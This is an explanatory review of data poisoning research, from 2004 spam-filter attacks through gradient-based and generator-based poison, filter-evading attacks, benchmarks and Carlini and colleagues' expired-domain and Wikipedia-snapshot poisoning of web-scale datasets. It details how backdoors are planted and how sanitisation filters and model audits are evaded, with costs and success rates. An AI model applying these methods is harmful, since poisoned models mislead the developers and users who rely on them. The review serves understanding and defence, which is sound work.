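# Using AI to automate data poisoning: how such attacks would work and what the evidence shows

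## What data poisoning is and which parts of it can be automated

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data used to train an AI model. An attacker adds or alters items in that data so that when a developer trains a model on it, the model behaves as the attacker wants. For most of the field's history, people made the poisoned data by hand or with purpose-written algorithms. More recently, researchers have given parts of the job to AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in several steps. *AutoBackdoor* (2025), for instance, presents a framework in which such agents generate the poisoned data for a test attack.

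A small invented example shows how data poisoning works. An online kitchenware shop wants a classifier, a program that sorts new customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Its training data are 20,000 public reviews, each with the customer's star rating. The rating is the label, the output the model should learn to produce. The model is a large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, the model predicts a review's label, and the training program compares the prediction with the real label and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After many passes through the data, the parameters reflect any links between words and ratings in those reviews, including links that somebody put there on purpose.

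Suppose 40 of the reviews mention a certain steel whisk, and 36 of those are favourable. A rival seller then adds 60 unfavourable reviews of the whisk. These 60 reviews are the poison samples. Their number is the poison count, and their share of all the training data, about 0.3%, is the poisoning rate. They reduce the favourable share of the whisk's reviews from 90% to 36%. Because poison samples can make up most of the data on a rare subject even when the overall rate is tiny, it matters whether a study gives the count or the rate. In 2025, researchers at the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents were enough to plant a behaviour in language models of several sizes.

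The shop could avoid the problem by paying its own staff to write and label everything, but few organisations can afford that. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) say developers turn to outside sources they have no grounds to trust because gathering and labelling data is expensive.

### Where outsiders' data comes in

A large language model is trained in stages, and different people can reach the training data at each one. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of text. The correct answer is the next token in the text rather than a separate label, so whoever writes a page controls both the example and the answer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens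 of training data. Developers collect that much text by scraping public sources, so they have little chance of reading it before training.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Developers show the model sample answers and then reward it for answers that people prefer. The datasets are far smaller than those used in pretraining, so a handful of poison samples can make up a noticeable share. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of three attacks on such data, with poisoning rates of 10%, 4.5% (20 of 440 samples) and 1%. Getting the samples into the dataset is the harder part, since an attacker would have to corrupt a dataset that others reuse, work as one of the people who write or rate answers, or use a provider's fine-tuning interface, which lets customers train its model further on their own files.

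A third way to poison the training data is through user feedback. If the shop puts a "was this sorted correctly?" button under each review and retrains the classifier every month on the clicks, the rival can click false answers. The rival can also check the next month's classifier and try again, a chance it wouldn't have if the shop trained the classifier only once.

Retrieval poisoning targets the material a model reads while answering, rather than its training data. Many systems search a document store or the web and give the model what they find along with the user's question. Suppose the shop adds an assistant that summarises a product's current reviews. A planted review can spoil the summary without changing the model's parameters. Deleting that review fixes the next summary, whereas deleting a poison sample after training does not repair the model, because the sample has already changed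 the parameters. NIST treats control of training data and control of the resources a model reads at runtime as separate attacker capabilities. One planted page can serve both purposes if a developer scrapes it for training this year and a search tool fetches it next year.

### What attackers want and what they can reach

The crudest goal is general damage. The rival posts thousands of reviews whose stars contradict their text, and the classifier gets worse at everything. NIST points out that such an attack is usually easy to notice because the ordinary accuracy figures drop. A targeted error makes the model misclassify particular cases, such as reviews of the whisk, while it works normally elsewhere. A bias skews how the model treats a whole subject or group of people. For example, the shop's classifier might rate a complaint in dialect as angrier than the same complaint in standard spelling.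 *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines that kind of harm.

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a cue chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. For example, a rival might plant five-star reviews that all contain an odd phrase, so that a model trained on them associates the phrase with praise and classifies a damning review containing it as favourable. The attacker normally has to act twice, first in the training data and later when the system is in use. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control at both points. But *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) includes attacks in which nobody alters the later input, because the planted behaviour is triggered by something that users bring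 up anyway.

Researchers measure the result as an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. If a tester writes 200 unfavourable reviews containing the odd phrase and the classifier marks 150 of them favourable, the rate is 75%. This number can mislead on its own, because a broken model that calls every review favourable would score 100%. Careful studies therefore also report the model's performance on clean inputs, which a successful backdoor should leave almost unchanged.

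An attacker's access consists of what they can change and what they know. The rival in the example chooses both the words and the stars. If shop employees assigned the labels instead, the rival would control only the words and would need correctly labeled samples that still teach the model the wrong thing. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning. An attacker who can alter the training procedure or hand over a finished model has far more power, and Fendley and colleagues call this case model poisoning.

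*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard terms for how much an attacker knows. White-box access means full knowledge of the model, black-box access means the attacker can only send it queries, and gray-box access means partial knowledge, such as the training data or the model's design without its parameters. A study can assume more knowledge than its label suggests. Fendley and colleagues observe that many papers on data poisoning assume an attacker who knows the victim's training procedure and can test the attack on it beforehand. A person who posts reviews on a public website would rarely know that much.

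### Three tasks for a machine

The rival's attack on the shop consists of choosing sources, tuning samples and hiding traces. Software could do any one of these tasks while a person does the others.

Choosing sources means working out which material the developer will collect and where a few additions would make a difference. The shop may use only reviews from confirmed buyers, or only those more than a month old, and a review that doesn't qualify has no effect. Experimenters often skip this task. Li and colleagues include access to the training set in their definition of data poisoning. That is reasonable for studying how poison affects a model, but an experimenter who adds poison directly to a training file has not tested whether an outsider could have put it there.

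Tuning means revising the samples until they have the intended effect. It differs from mass production, in which a language model can write a thousand reviews in an afternoon without anyone checking that a single one works. Tuning is difficult because nobody knows for certain what a poison sample does until a model has trained on it. Cinà and colleagues describe this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to train a model on the clean data plus the poison, and the outer problem is to change the poison so that the resulting model comes closer to the attacker's goal. An exact solution requires training the model again after each change to the poison. A fixed trigger avoids this computation, but the attack may be weaker and easier to detect. Cinà and colleagues consider optimised samples more effective and stealthier, though they require more computation.

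Hiding traces, or camouflage, means making poison samples hard to tell from clean data, either by reading them or by statistics. An employee may notice a glowing review with a one-star rating. A program may detect sixty reviews that share an unusual run of words, even if each of them reads well. Successful camouflage is usually called "stealthiness", but Fendley and colleagues found that some papers use the term for poison that is hard to detect and others for poison that makes up a small fraction of the data. They separate the stealthiness of the data from that of the trained model, because defenders can inspect both. A data-level defence checks or changes the data before training, for example by filtering or paraphrasing it. A model audit examines the trained model for planted behaviour, by questioning it or by inspecting its internals.

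Camouflage and tuning conflict. Filters rely on the observation that poison usually differs from ordinary data, and NIST describes a trade-off between an attack's success and the detectability of its samples. A rival who softens the sixty reviews until they look like all the others may also remove whatever made them work. Rewriting also doesn't change the data's provenance, which is the record of where it came from and who has changed it, so sixty varied reviews are still suspicious if they come from sixty accounts that all opened on the same day.

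### Where the feedback comes from

Tuning needs some signal about whether a revision helped. There are four places to get one, and each leaves a different question unanswered.

| Source of feedback | In the shop's case | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A judge of the text | A person or a language model reads each draft review and scores how natural or persuasive it seems | Whether any classifier would learn the intended lesson from it |
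| A surrogate model | The rival trains a classifier of their own on similar reviews plus the poison, and tests that | Whether the shop's classifier, with other data and settings, would react in the same way |
| The target itself | The rival waits until the shop has retrained, then posts test reviews and sees how the classifier sorts them | Which of the planted reviews made the difference |
| A defence | The rival runs drafts through a spam filter, or watches which reviews the shop deletes | Whether the surviving reviews still have any effect |

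A surrogate is a model that the attacker controls and uses as a stand-in for the target. Cinà and colleagues found that most poisoning attacks made without inside knowledge of the target used one. They also report that attacks computed on a surrogate carry over to the target with high probability under mild conditions, though their survey deals mostly with image classifiers. How closely the two models match matters a good deal, so an experiment that gives the surrogate the same design, data and training settings as the target removes most of the uncertainty a real attacker would face.

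Feedback from the target would be the most valuable, but it is probably the slowest to obtain. Someone who tries to fool a finished model with a misleading input gets an answer to every query, and NIST mentions such attacks succeeding with fewer than 1,000 queries. A poisoner learns nothing new from querying the model until the developer has trained on the new samples. This allows about thirty trials a month against a shop that retrains every night, but only one against a language model that its developer pretrains once. Fine-tuning interfaces are an exception, because the customer who uploads the data can also query the resulting model.

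An attacker who has a copy of a defence can quickly test poisoned data against it. Here too, a stand-in may differ from the real defence, so passing a public spam filter is weaker evidence than passing the filter that the shop runs.

Papers call an attack "adaptive" when somebody revises it in response to feedback, but the term is not very informative unless the source of the feedback is given. NIST's taxonomy alone uses it both for an attacker who takes account of the defences in place and for one who adjusts a conversation, turn by turn, to a chatbot's replies. Suppose one rival has written reviews that satisfy a language-model judge, and another has written reviews that get past the shop's own filter. Both attacks are adaptive, but only the second rival has learned anything about the shop. Adaptation matters just as much for claims about safety, because fixed attacks are an easy test of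 a defence. NIST advises researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, and notes that new defences often look very powerful until somebody tries an attack the researchers did not foresee.

### From a simulation to an attack in the world

Evidence about poisoning comes in four grades, according to how much of the path to a deployed system it covers.

In a small simulation, researchers put poisoned samples directly into a limited dataset, train a model on it and measure the result. The test with 20 poisoned samples among 440 is an example. These simulations can show that a model can learn the planted behaviour, but they leave out data collection and filtering, and often later training as well.

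A test through a full training pipeline puts the poison through the same cleaning, pretraining and post-training as a developer's data. For the shop, this would mean using its real rules for picking reviews, its real spam filter and its usual training run. Poison can fail at any of these steps, so a high success rate at this grade is much stronger evidence than the same rate in a simulation.

In a test on a commercial system, the researchers work with a company's product and do not control its inner workings. This makes the test more realistic but gives them less insight, since they may never learn why an attempt failed. The result also holds only for that product at that time.

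An observed attack is one that somebody carried out for their own ends. NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over part of the training process, but it lists documented cases against early chatbots, spam filters and malware classifiers. To count fully, a case needs evidence that somebody planted the data and that the model changed as a result. A burst of fake whisk reviews would establish that somebody planted the data. To show that the reviews changed the classifier, the shop would have to retrain it without them and compare the two versions.

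## 2004 to 2023: Poison computed against a model, then against its filters

Spam filters gave attackers an early chance to tamper with training data because many filters keep learning from the mail they receive. A statistical or "Bayesian" filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and uses those counts to score each new message. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviews attempts to confuse such filters, including two attacks on the filter POPFile that he presented at MIT in 2004.

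In the passive attack, Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message and got no feedback about what happened to it. Only 0.04% of the altered messages reached the inbox. In the active attack, each message also contained a web bug, a remote image that alerts the sender when the recipient's mail program loads it. Whenever a message got through, he trained a second filter on its random words. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. The attack was impractical, however, because the most useful words are the names and work terms in each recipient's own mail, so a spammer would have to repeat the process for every recipient. A recipient could also end the feedback by turning off remote images.

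Graham-Cumming called both attacks poisoning, although they were meant to get a message past a filter that had already been trained. His review also covers attacks on the training itself. In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd put common English words into the spam used to train a filter. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and flagged more legitimate mail. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

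Graham-Cumming then tried a training attack of his own. Many filters estimate how strongly a word indicates spam by dividing the number of spam messages that contain it by the total number of spam messages. A word that appears in 500 of 1,000 spam messages scores 50%. After another 9,000 spam messages without that word, its score drops to 5%. So he flooded a test filter with messages that each consisted of one meaningless eight-letter word, and the filter retrained itself on all of them. With 100 such messages for every real spam message, the filter caught just under 97% of real spam, down from 99.80%. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 pieces of spam into the inbox, or about 3,400 for each. Deleting rare words from the filter's records would have stopped the attack.

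Later attacks needed much less data. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes filter's mailing list, Mason (2008) quoted a new study by Nelson and colleagues in which controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. Nelson and colleagues filled spam with entire dictionaries, so that after training the filter treated ordinary words as suspicious. Mason added that he had not seen spammers use such attacks.

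### Two problems, one inside the other

A dictionary is a blunt instrument. To find the poison that does the most damage, an attacker has to work out what the victim's training will make of it. The two nested problems from section 1 form a two-level optimisation problem. In symbols:

min over P of A(θ(P)), where θ(P) = arg min over θ of L(C ∪ P, θ)

C is the clean data, P is the poison and θ is the model's parameters. L is the training loss, the error that the victim's training program is designed to reduce, and "arg min" means the parameters at which that error is lowest. A is the attacker's loss, which is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants, such as labeling a certain photograph of a bird as a dog. The attacker can influence θ only through P. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats the field's other methods as approximate ways of solving this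 problem.

Testing candidate poison samples one by one requires a new training run for each. A gradient would avoid most of this trial and error by giving the direction in which to change each sample. But to compute it, the attacker has to know how a slight change to one training sample would change the fully trained parameters.

For simple models there is an exact formula. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, explain why it becomes impractical for larger ones. It requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, so computing time grows with the cube of the number of parameters and memory with the square. Doubling the number of parameters makes the computation take eight times as long. ResNet-18, an image classifier used in many experiments of this period, has about 11 million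 parameters, so its matrix would have roughly 120 trillion entries. The formula also assumes that training has reached an exact optimum, which is rarely true of a neural network.

ResNet-18 is also much smaller than a modern language model, and most of the other models in these experiments were smaller still. The success rates from these years are therefore a poor guide to how well poisoning would work on the systems that companies deploy now, though the experiments do show where the methods came from.

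### The price of camouflage

A learner that estimates a mean is simple enough to attack by hand. Suppose it starts with 100 clean points whose average is 0. An attacker who wants the estimate to be as high as possible adds five points at 10. The estimate becomes 50/105, or about 0.48.

The gradient here is constant, since moving one poison point up by 1 raises the estimate by 1/105 wherever the point already is. The attacker should therefore push the points as high as possible. Five points at 100 would raise the estimate to 4.76.

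Now suppose that all the clean points lie between −3 and 3, and the defender discards everything outside that range. The five points at 10 disappear and the estimate returns to 0. The attacker's best option is now to put points at 3, where five of them move the estimate to 15/105, or about 0.14. Getting back to 0.48 takes about 19 points, since 57/119 is 0.48, and this raises the poisoning rate from under 5% to 16%. To evade the filter, the attacker needs nearly four times as many poisoned points and has to get every extra one into the data without anyone noticing.

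An attacker has more options with real data than with a single number, which can only be too high or too low. A photograph has thousands of pixel values, so a filter that limits its overall distance from normal still allows small changes in many directions. Much of the later work on poisoning consists of finding the directions that affect training most.

### Following the gradient

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) extended the approach in the example from a mean to a working classifier. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. The boundary shifts smoothly when a nearby training point moves, so they could calculate the gradient exactly. Their program copies a point from one class and gives it the label of the other. It then calculates which small change to the point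 would most increase the classifier's error on a separate set of examples, makes that change, updates the classifier and repeats until the error stops rising.

Biggio and colleagues tested the program on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7s and 1s, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, one poison image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, considerably more than a random false label did. However, the training set was very small, and the results varied widely from run to run. They also assumed that the attacker knows the training data and the algorithm. They regard this as generally unrealistic and present the attack as a worst case.

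The exact calculation cannot be done for neural networks, so in 2017 Muñoz-González and colleagues approximated it with back-gradient optimisation. Their program trains the model for a limited number of steps, then goes through those steps in reverse, adding up how a small change in the poison sample would have affected each one. It reconstructs the earlier versions of the model on the way back, so it does not have to store them. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of steps.

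The tests were still small. With 100 training emails and poison making up about 15% of the data, error rose to as much as 30% for two linear spam classifiers and 25% for a neural network with ten hidden units. The method could also cause one particular mistake. In a test with 1,000 training images of handwritten digits, a poisoning rate below 4% raised the error on 8s from about 20% to about 50%, mostly because the classifier misread them as 3s. Poison computed on one linear classifier worked about as well on the other, but less well on the neural network. Poison computed on the network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. The choice of surrogate model therefore mattered even when attacker and victim used the same training data.

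Back-gradient optimisation did not work on larger networks. For a time the usual alternative was feature collision, best known from the Poison Frogs attack. The attacker slightly alters a training picture of, for example, a tree until a network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of a chosen picture of a stop sign. A victim who fine-tunes the same network on the altered picture may end up with a model that labels the stop sign as a tree. The attack depends on the victim starting from a network the attacker knows, because a network trained from scratch forms different internal representations, which no longer match.

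Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, returned to the two-level problem and found that an approximate solution works better for an attacker than a precise one. Their program simulates only two training steps. It adjusts the poison images so that, after those steps, a surrogate model is a little closer to giving the target image the wrong label. It does this with 24 surrogates at different stages of training, restarting each from new random parameters once it has trained long enough. With only one surrogate, the poison became fitted to that network and failed on others. A real attacker doesn't know the random starting point of the victim's training, so the poison has to work from many starting points.

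The main tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. All the poison images kept their correct labels and looked almost unchanged. With 500 of them, or 1% of the data, networks trained from scratch gave the target image the attacker's label in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the network and the pair of classes. The networks' accuracy on other images hardly changed. Preparing 500 poison images took about six GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). When the victim fine-tuned a network that the attacker already had, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with only 25 poison images.

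Huang and colleagues also tested their attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier on a customer's images without revealing how. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the attack succeeded in slightly more than 15% of cases. They computed the poison on a surrogate model whose design had no known connection to Google's, which makes this one of the more realistic results of the period. But the researchers uploaded the whole dataset themselves, so the experiment tested only whether the poison would work in an unfamiliar training process.

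### Cheaper gradients and larger datasets

Later in 2020, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, made the computation much cheaper. Their idea starts from something the attacker isn't able to do, which is to add the target image to the training data with the wrong label. Training on that image would push the model's parameters in a certain direction. The attacker can compute this direction on a finished model, and then alter other images until training on them pushes the parameters the same way. The program minimises

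B = 1 − cos(g(target), g(poison))

where g(target) is the training gradient of the mislabelled target, g(poison) is the sum of the gradients of the poison images, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. B is 0 when the two directions coincide and 1 when they are at right angles. If they stay close throughout training, each step that reduces the victim's error on the poison images also brings the model nearer to the attacker's goal.

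The attacker matches the directions on one finished model, but a victim's parameters take many other values during training, so the directions may not stay close. Geiping and colleagues proved that the attack works if they do, under conditions on the size of the training steps. They also measured the angle between the directions during training. On a poisoned dataset the directions stayed positively aligned to the end, while on clean data they soon became negatively aligned.

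The method uses one trained model and processes only the poison images, so the compute it needs doesn't depend on the size of the whole dataset. Geiping and colleagues report that computing poison for ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, took under four GPU-hours. They estimate that MetaPoison would have needed over 500 GPU-days. With 0.05% of the images altered, a newly trained ResNet-18 gave the target the wrong label 80% of the time.

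An attacker who guesses the victim's training routine wrongly could lose most of the poison's effect. Developers often shift, crop and mirror images at random during training, a practice called data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, poison computed without allowing for augmentation succeeded in 100% of runs when the victim trained without augmentation, but in only 32.5% when the victim used it. Geiping and colleagues raised the second rate to 91% by building the same random changes into their own computation.

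Their test on Cloud AutoML was small, with one target image and five training runs. The attacker's label was the service's top answer in one run and among its top five answers in all five runs. Later researchers applied the two-level approach in other areas. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) mentions attacks that alter vehicle trajectories to target self-driving systems, and attacks on models that learn from unlabelled images.

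### Generators and trial and error

The gradient methods compute a new set of poison images for each target. Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, instead trained a network to produce poison in quantity. In an ordinary generative adversarial network, a generator makes artificial examples and a discriminator learns to tell them from genuine ones, so that each improves against the other. Their system, pGAN, adds the classifier under attack as a third network. The generator learns to reduce

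α × (the discriminator's success) + (1 − α) × (the classifier's success)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the attacker chooses. At α = 1, the generator only imitates genuine data. At α = 0, it only tries to damage the classifier. The attacker can thus decide how much effect to give up for camouflage, much as the attacker in the mean example could decide how far out to put the points.

In a synthetic test with two overlapping groups of points, the generator at intermediate settings placed poison near the edge of the group it was imitating, on the side where the groups overlap. Points there still look ordinary, and they lie close to the classifier's boundary between the groups.

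Muñoz-González and colleagues then tested pGAN against a filter that discards samples too far from their nearest neighbours in a trusted set, which they had set to discard 5% of genuine images. At every α from 0.1 upwards, the filter discarded a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine images. The generator did not produce the unusual cases that real data contain.

The damage was modest, however. The error of a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 5s rose from 2.5% to just over 12%, and only once poison made up 40% of the training data. The gap between poisoned and clean classifiers also narrowed as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images. Causing one specific error took much less poison. In a test with all ten digits, a poisoning rate of 4% raised the share of 3s that the classifier read as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%. The attacker in these experiments controlled the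 labels and usually had full knowledge of the target, so these results too are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of real attacks.

Gradient methods and pGAN both need a model whose internal calculations the attacker can follow. Reinforcement learning can work without one. A program tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that score well, without needing access to whatever produces the scores. Researchers have since used reinforcement learning to protect text as well.

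Recommender systems were a natural target because their training data consist largely of users' clicks. In *PoisonRec* (2020), Song and colleagues had a program control fake accounts and choose which items each one clicked. The recommender then trained on those clicks, and the program's score depended on how often the promoted item appeared in other users' recommendations, so the feedback came from the target itself. Song and colleagues could update their own copy of the recommender after every round. An attacker on a live shopping site would have to wait for the site to retrain its recommender, and each round would leave more suspicious clicks in the site's records.

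Li, Sun and Zheng avoided the wait in *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (2022) by moving the trial and error into a simulation. In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model on their own data and send only their parameter changes to a central server. The attacker controls a few participants and uses the shared model to estimate what everyone else's data look like. The attacker then uses this estimate to simulate the whole system, trains an attack program in the simulation and uses that program against the real system. The attack's success depends on how accurate the simulation is. The method is closer to model poisoning than to data poisoning, since the attacker's participants send altered parameter changes and need not alter any data.

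In all of these experiments, the researchers decided where to plant the data and put the poison or fake accounts in place themselves. They automated only the tuning and some of the camouflage.

### Filters that look inside the model

Early optimised poison was fairly easy to catch. The calculation did not require the samples to stay close to ordinary data, so the most damaging ones often lay far from it, like the points at 100 in the mean example. A filter based on distance could remove many of them.

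Backdoors are harder to filter by distance, because an image with a small trigger in one corner is otherwise ordinary. In 2018, two groups proposed recording a trained model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, for each image in the training data. If the model has learned a backdoor, it labels a triggered image based on the trigger rather than the features it uses for other images in the class, so the image's activations may differ from theirs even when its pixels look normal.

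In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Madry take the activations for one class at a time and find the direction in which they vary most. Triggered images tend to lie far out along that direction, so the defender deletes the most extreme images and retrains the model. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues sort each class's activations into two groups. A clean class usually splits into groups of similar size with no clear gap between them, while a poisoned class splits into the genuine images and a smaller, distinct group of triggered ones.

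Both filters removed most of the poison in their original tests, which used small image classifiers and, for clustering, also a simple text classifier. Researchers have since tried them on language-model data. Li and colleagues class spectral signatures among the defences that clean data before training, although the defender must first train a model on the suspect data to use it. This takes little extra computation for a small classifier. The more serious limitation is the assumption that poisoned and clean data can be told apart by the model's internal representations of them.

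Meanwhile, attackers had started to account for the filter. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang added the defender's rules to the two-level problem as constraints, so the search considered only poison that would pass the filter. They also placed the poison samples close together. A filter that looks for isolated points is unlikely to remove a sample with several near neighbours, even if those neighbours are also poison.

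Many filters also define the normal range using the same data they are checking, so the poison can shift that range. In the mean example, suppose the defender discards points more than 3 away from the average of all the data, poison included. Nineteen poison points at 3 move the average to 0.48 and the upper limit to 3.48. The attacker can then move the points further out, which raises the limit again, until the points settle at 3.57 and the estimate at 0.57. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang handled this dependence by recomputing the constraints as the attack progressed.

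With 3% poison, attacks designed to get past the filters raised a classifier's error from 3% to 24% on Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. Older attacks that ignored the filters failed against the same defences, which illustrates why fixed attacks are an easy test of a defence. The classifiers were linear, and Muñoz-González and colleagues considered the method too computationally demanding for many practical uses.

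The poison from *Witches' Brew* got past filters without any such constraint. Geiping and colleagues found that poisoned and clean images were distributed alike in the victim model's internal representation, so filters based on outliers did little better than guessing. Huang and colleagues had earlier found that MetaPoison's images did not cluster around the target the way feature-collision images do. Neither attack uses a trigger or needs its poison images to resemble the target.

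Geiping and colleagues found one partial defence, a form of differentially private training that adds noise to the gradients so that no single sample can influence the model very much. But bringing the attack's success below 15% on CIFAR-10 reduced ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, a loss few developers would accept.

After those results, looking inside a model still seemed to work against backdoors. Qi, Xie and colleagues tested that belief in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023). They reasoned that poison separates from clean data because the model learns to rely on the trigger alone, so they added the trigger to some images but kept their correct labels. The model then could not predict the label from the trigger alone and had to use the rest of the image too. They also varied the trigger and made it fainter in the training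 data than in later use. In tests on small image datasets, the activations of poisoned and clean images mixed, and filters that depend on separation missed much of the poison. The backdoor still worked in most cases.

Here again camouflage weakens the backdoor, because the correctly labelled images with the trigger counteract the association that the others teach. The experiments show that a backdoor can work without its poisoned images separating from clean ones inside the model. They don't show whether some other measurement would find the same poison, or whether the result holds for models of a different kind and size.

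### A common test for the attacks

By 2020, papers had reported many high success rates, but nobody could compare them because each group chose its own network, poisoning rate, training routine and limit on how far an image could change. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021, preprint 2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues tested a range of attacks under common conditions and found that many were fragile. Changing the test set-up in ways that ordinarily vary between developers could remove most of an attack's effect.

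Geiping and colleagues reprint some of the benchmark's scores beside their own. The test trains victim models from scratch on CIFAR-10. The attacker poisons 1% of the training data and can change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each score is an average over 100 fixed scenarios. All the attacks in the table, including the two backdoor attacks, leave the labels correct.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 | Average |
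| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poison Frogs (feature collision) | 0% | 1% | 3% | 1.33% |
| Convex Polytopes (a variant of feature collision) | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0.67% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1.00% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1.67% |
| Witches' Brew, one surrogate | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.67% |
| Witches' Brew, six surrogates of three designs | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.67% |

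Part of the test was arguably unfair to the older attacks. Feature collision assumes that the victim fine-tunes a network the attacker already knows, but the victims in that part trained new networks. This objection defends the original papers' results in the setting they tested, but it doesn't show that the attacks threaten developers in general.

*Witches' Brew* was the other reply to the critique, and Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland co-wrote both papers. Its average success rate of 30% to 41% on the benchmark was far above that of any older attack, so not all poisoning was fragile. But the scores also support the critique. In Geiping and colleagues' own main test, which allowed changes of up to 16 per pixel value and covered ten scenarios, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on ResNet-18 with the same 1% of poison. On the benchmark, which had a stricter limit on pixel changes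 and ten times as many scenarios, the rate on the same network was 45%.

The attack worked far more often on VGG11 when the attacker knew the victim's architecture in advance. Poison computed with a ResNet-18 as the only surrogate succeeded in 8% of the scenarios. The rate rose to 35% when the attacker used six surrogates, including two VGG11 networks.

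## 2023 to early 2025: The public web is shown to be alterable, and language models begin to write poison

The scores in that benchmark all apply to poison that is already in the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could get it there. They concentrated on how people assemble and share large public datasets, because hundreds of papers had already studied what poison does to a model.

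### Addresses that change hands

Most makers of datasets with several hundred million captioned pictures publish a list of web addresses and captions, because the pictures themselves are too large and legally too awkward to hand out as a single file. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years after the makers looked at them. By then some of the domain names may have expired, and an attacker who buys one can choose what its old addresses return. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning, because the makers and the later users see different content at the same address.

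The researchers examined ten image datasets in 2022. They looked up every domain from two data centres in May and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. Between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images in each dataset were on expired domains, and the oldest datasets were generally the worst affected. For about $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in any one of the datasets. In LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images, 0.01% is about 40,000 images.

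New datasets had the same weakness. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the images, so domains collected early on had time to lapse.

Expired domains are useful to an attacker only if people still download from them, so the researchers bought six for each dataset and logged the requests. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it fetched at least 90% of that dataset's images on the purchased domains and at least half of its requests were for those images. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

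To test the effect, they trained an image-and-text model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced some pictures. An attacker who buys a domain can change its pictures but not their captions, which are fixed in the index, so for each intended error the researchers replaced only pictures whose captions already suited it. They replaced 1,000 pictures per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The trained model gave six of ten target pictures the wrong label the researchers had chosen. In a second test, a safety filter built on the model flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe. All twenty attacks shared one training run, so the two success rates are rough estimates.

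Nobody outside the team received an altered image. The purchased domains returned an error for every image request, which downloading programs skip. On each domain, the team posted a page that explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner.

Carlini and colleagues also searched for earlier attackers by looking for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in a dataset of three million images, which belonged to a speculator and returned advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, although they could inspect only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains where pictures had changed.

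### Copies made on a timetable

Volunteers remove most vandalism from Wikipedia within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment will rarely end up in a training set. But developers usually get Wikipedia's text from a copy of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia releases twice a month. If a false edit is present when the copying program reaches an article, it stays in that copy even if a volunteer removes it from the live site ten minutes later.

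The copying program worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues could use public records of earlier copies to predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They use the term "frontrunning" for an attack that relies on such a prediction.

The researchers studied past edits rather than making test edits, which would have harmed the encyclopedia and its volunteers. They found that volunteers had taken more than an hour to undo about 32% of the edits they reversed over 18 months. By combining the reversal times with the error in their own predictions, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have got a false edit into the copy for 6.5% of English articles. Of the 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were more exposed than the English one.

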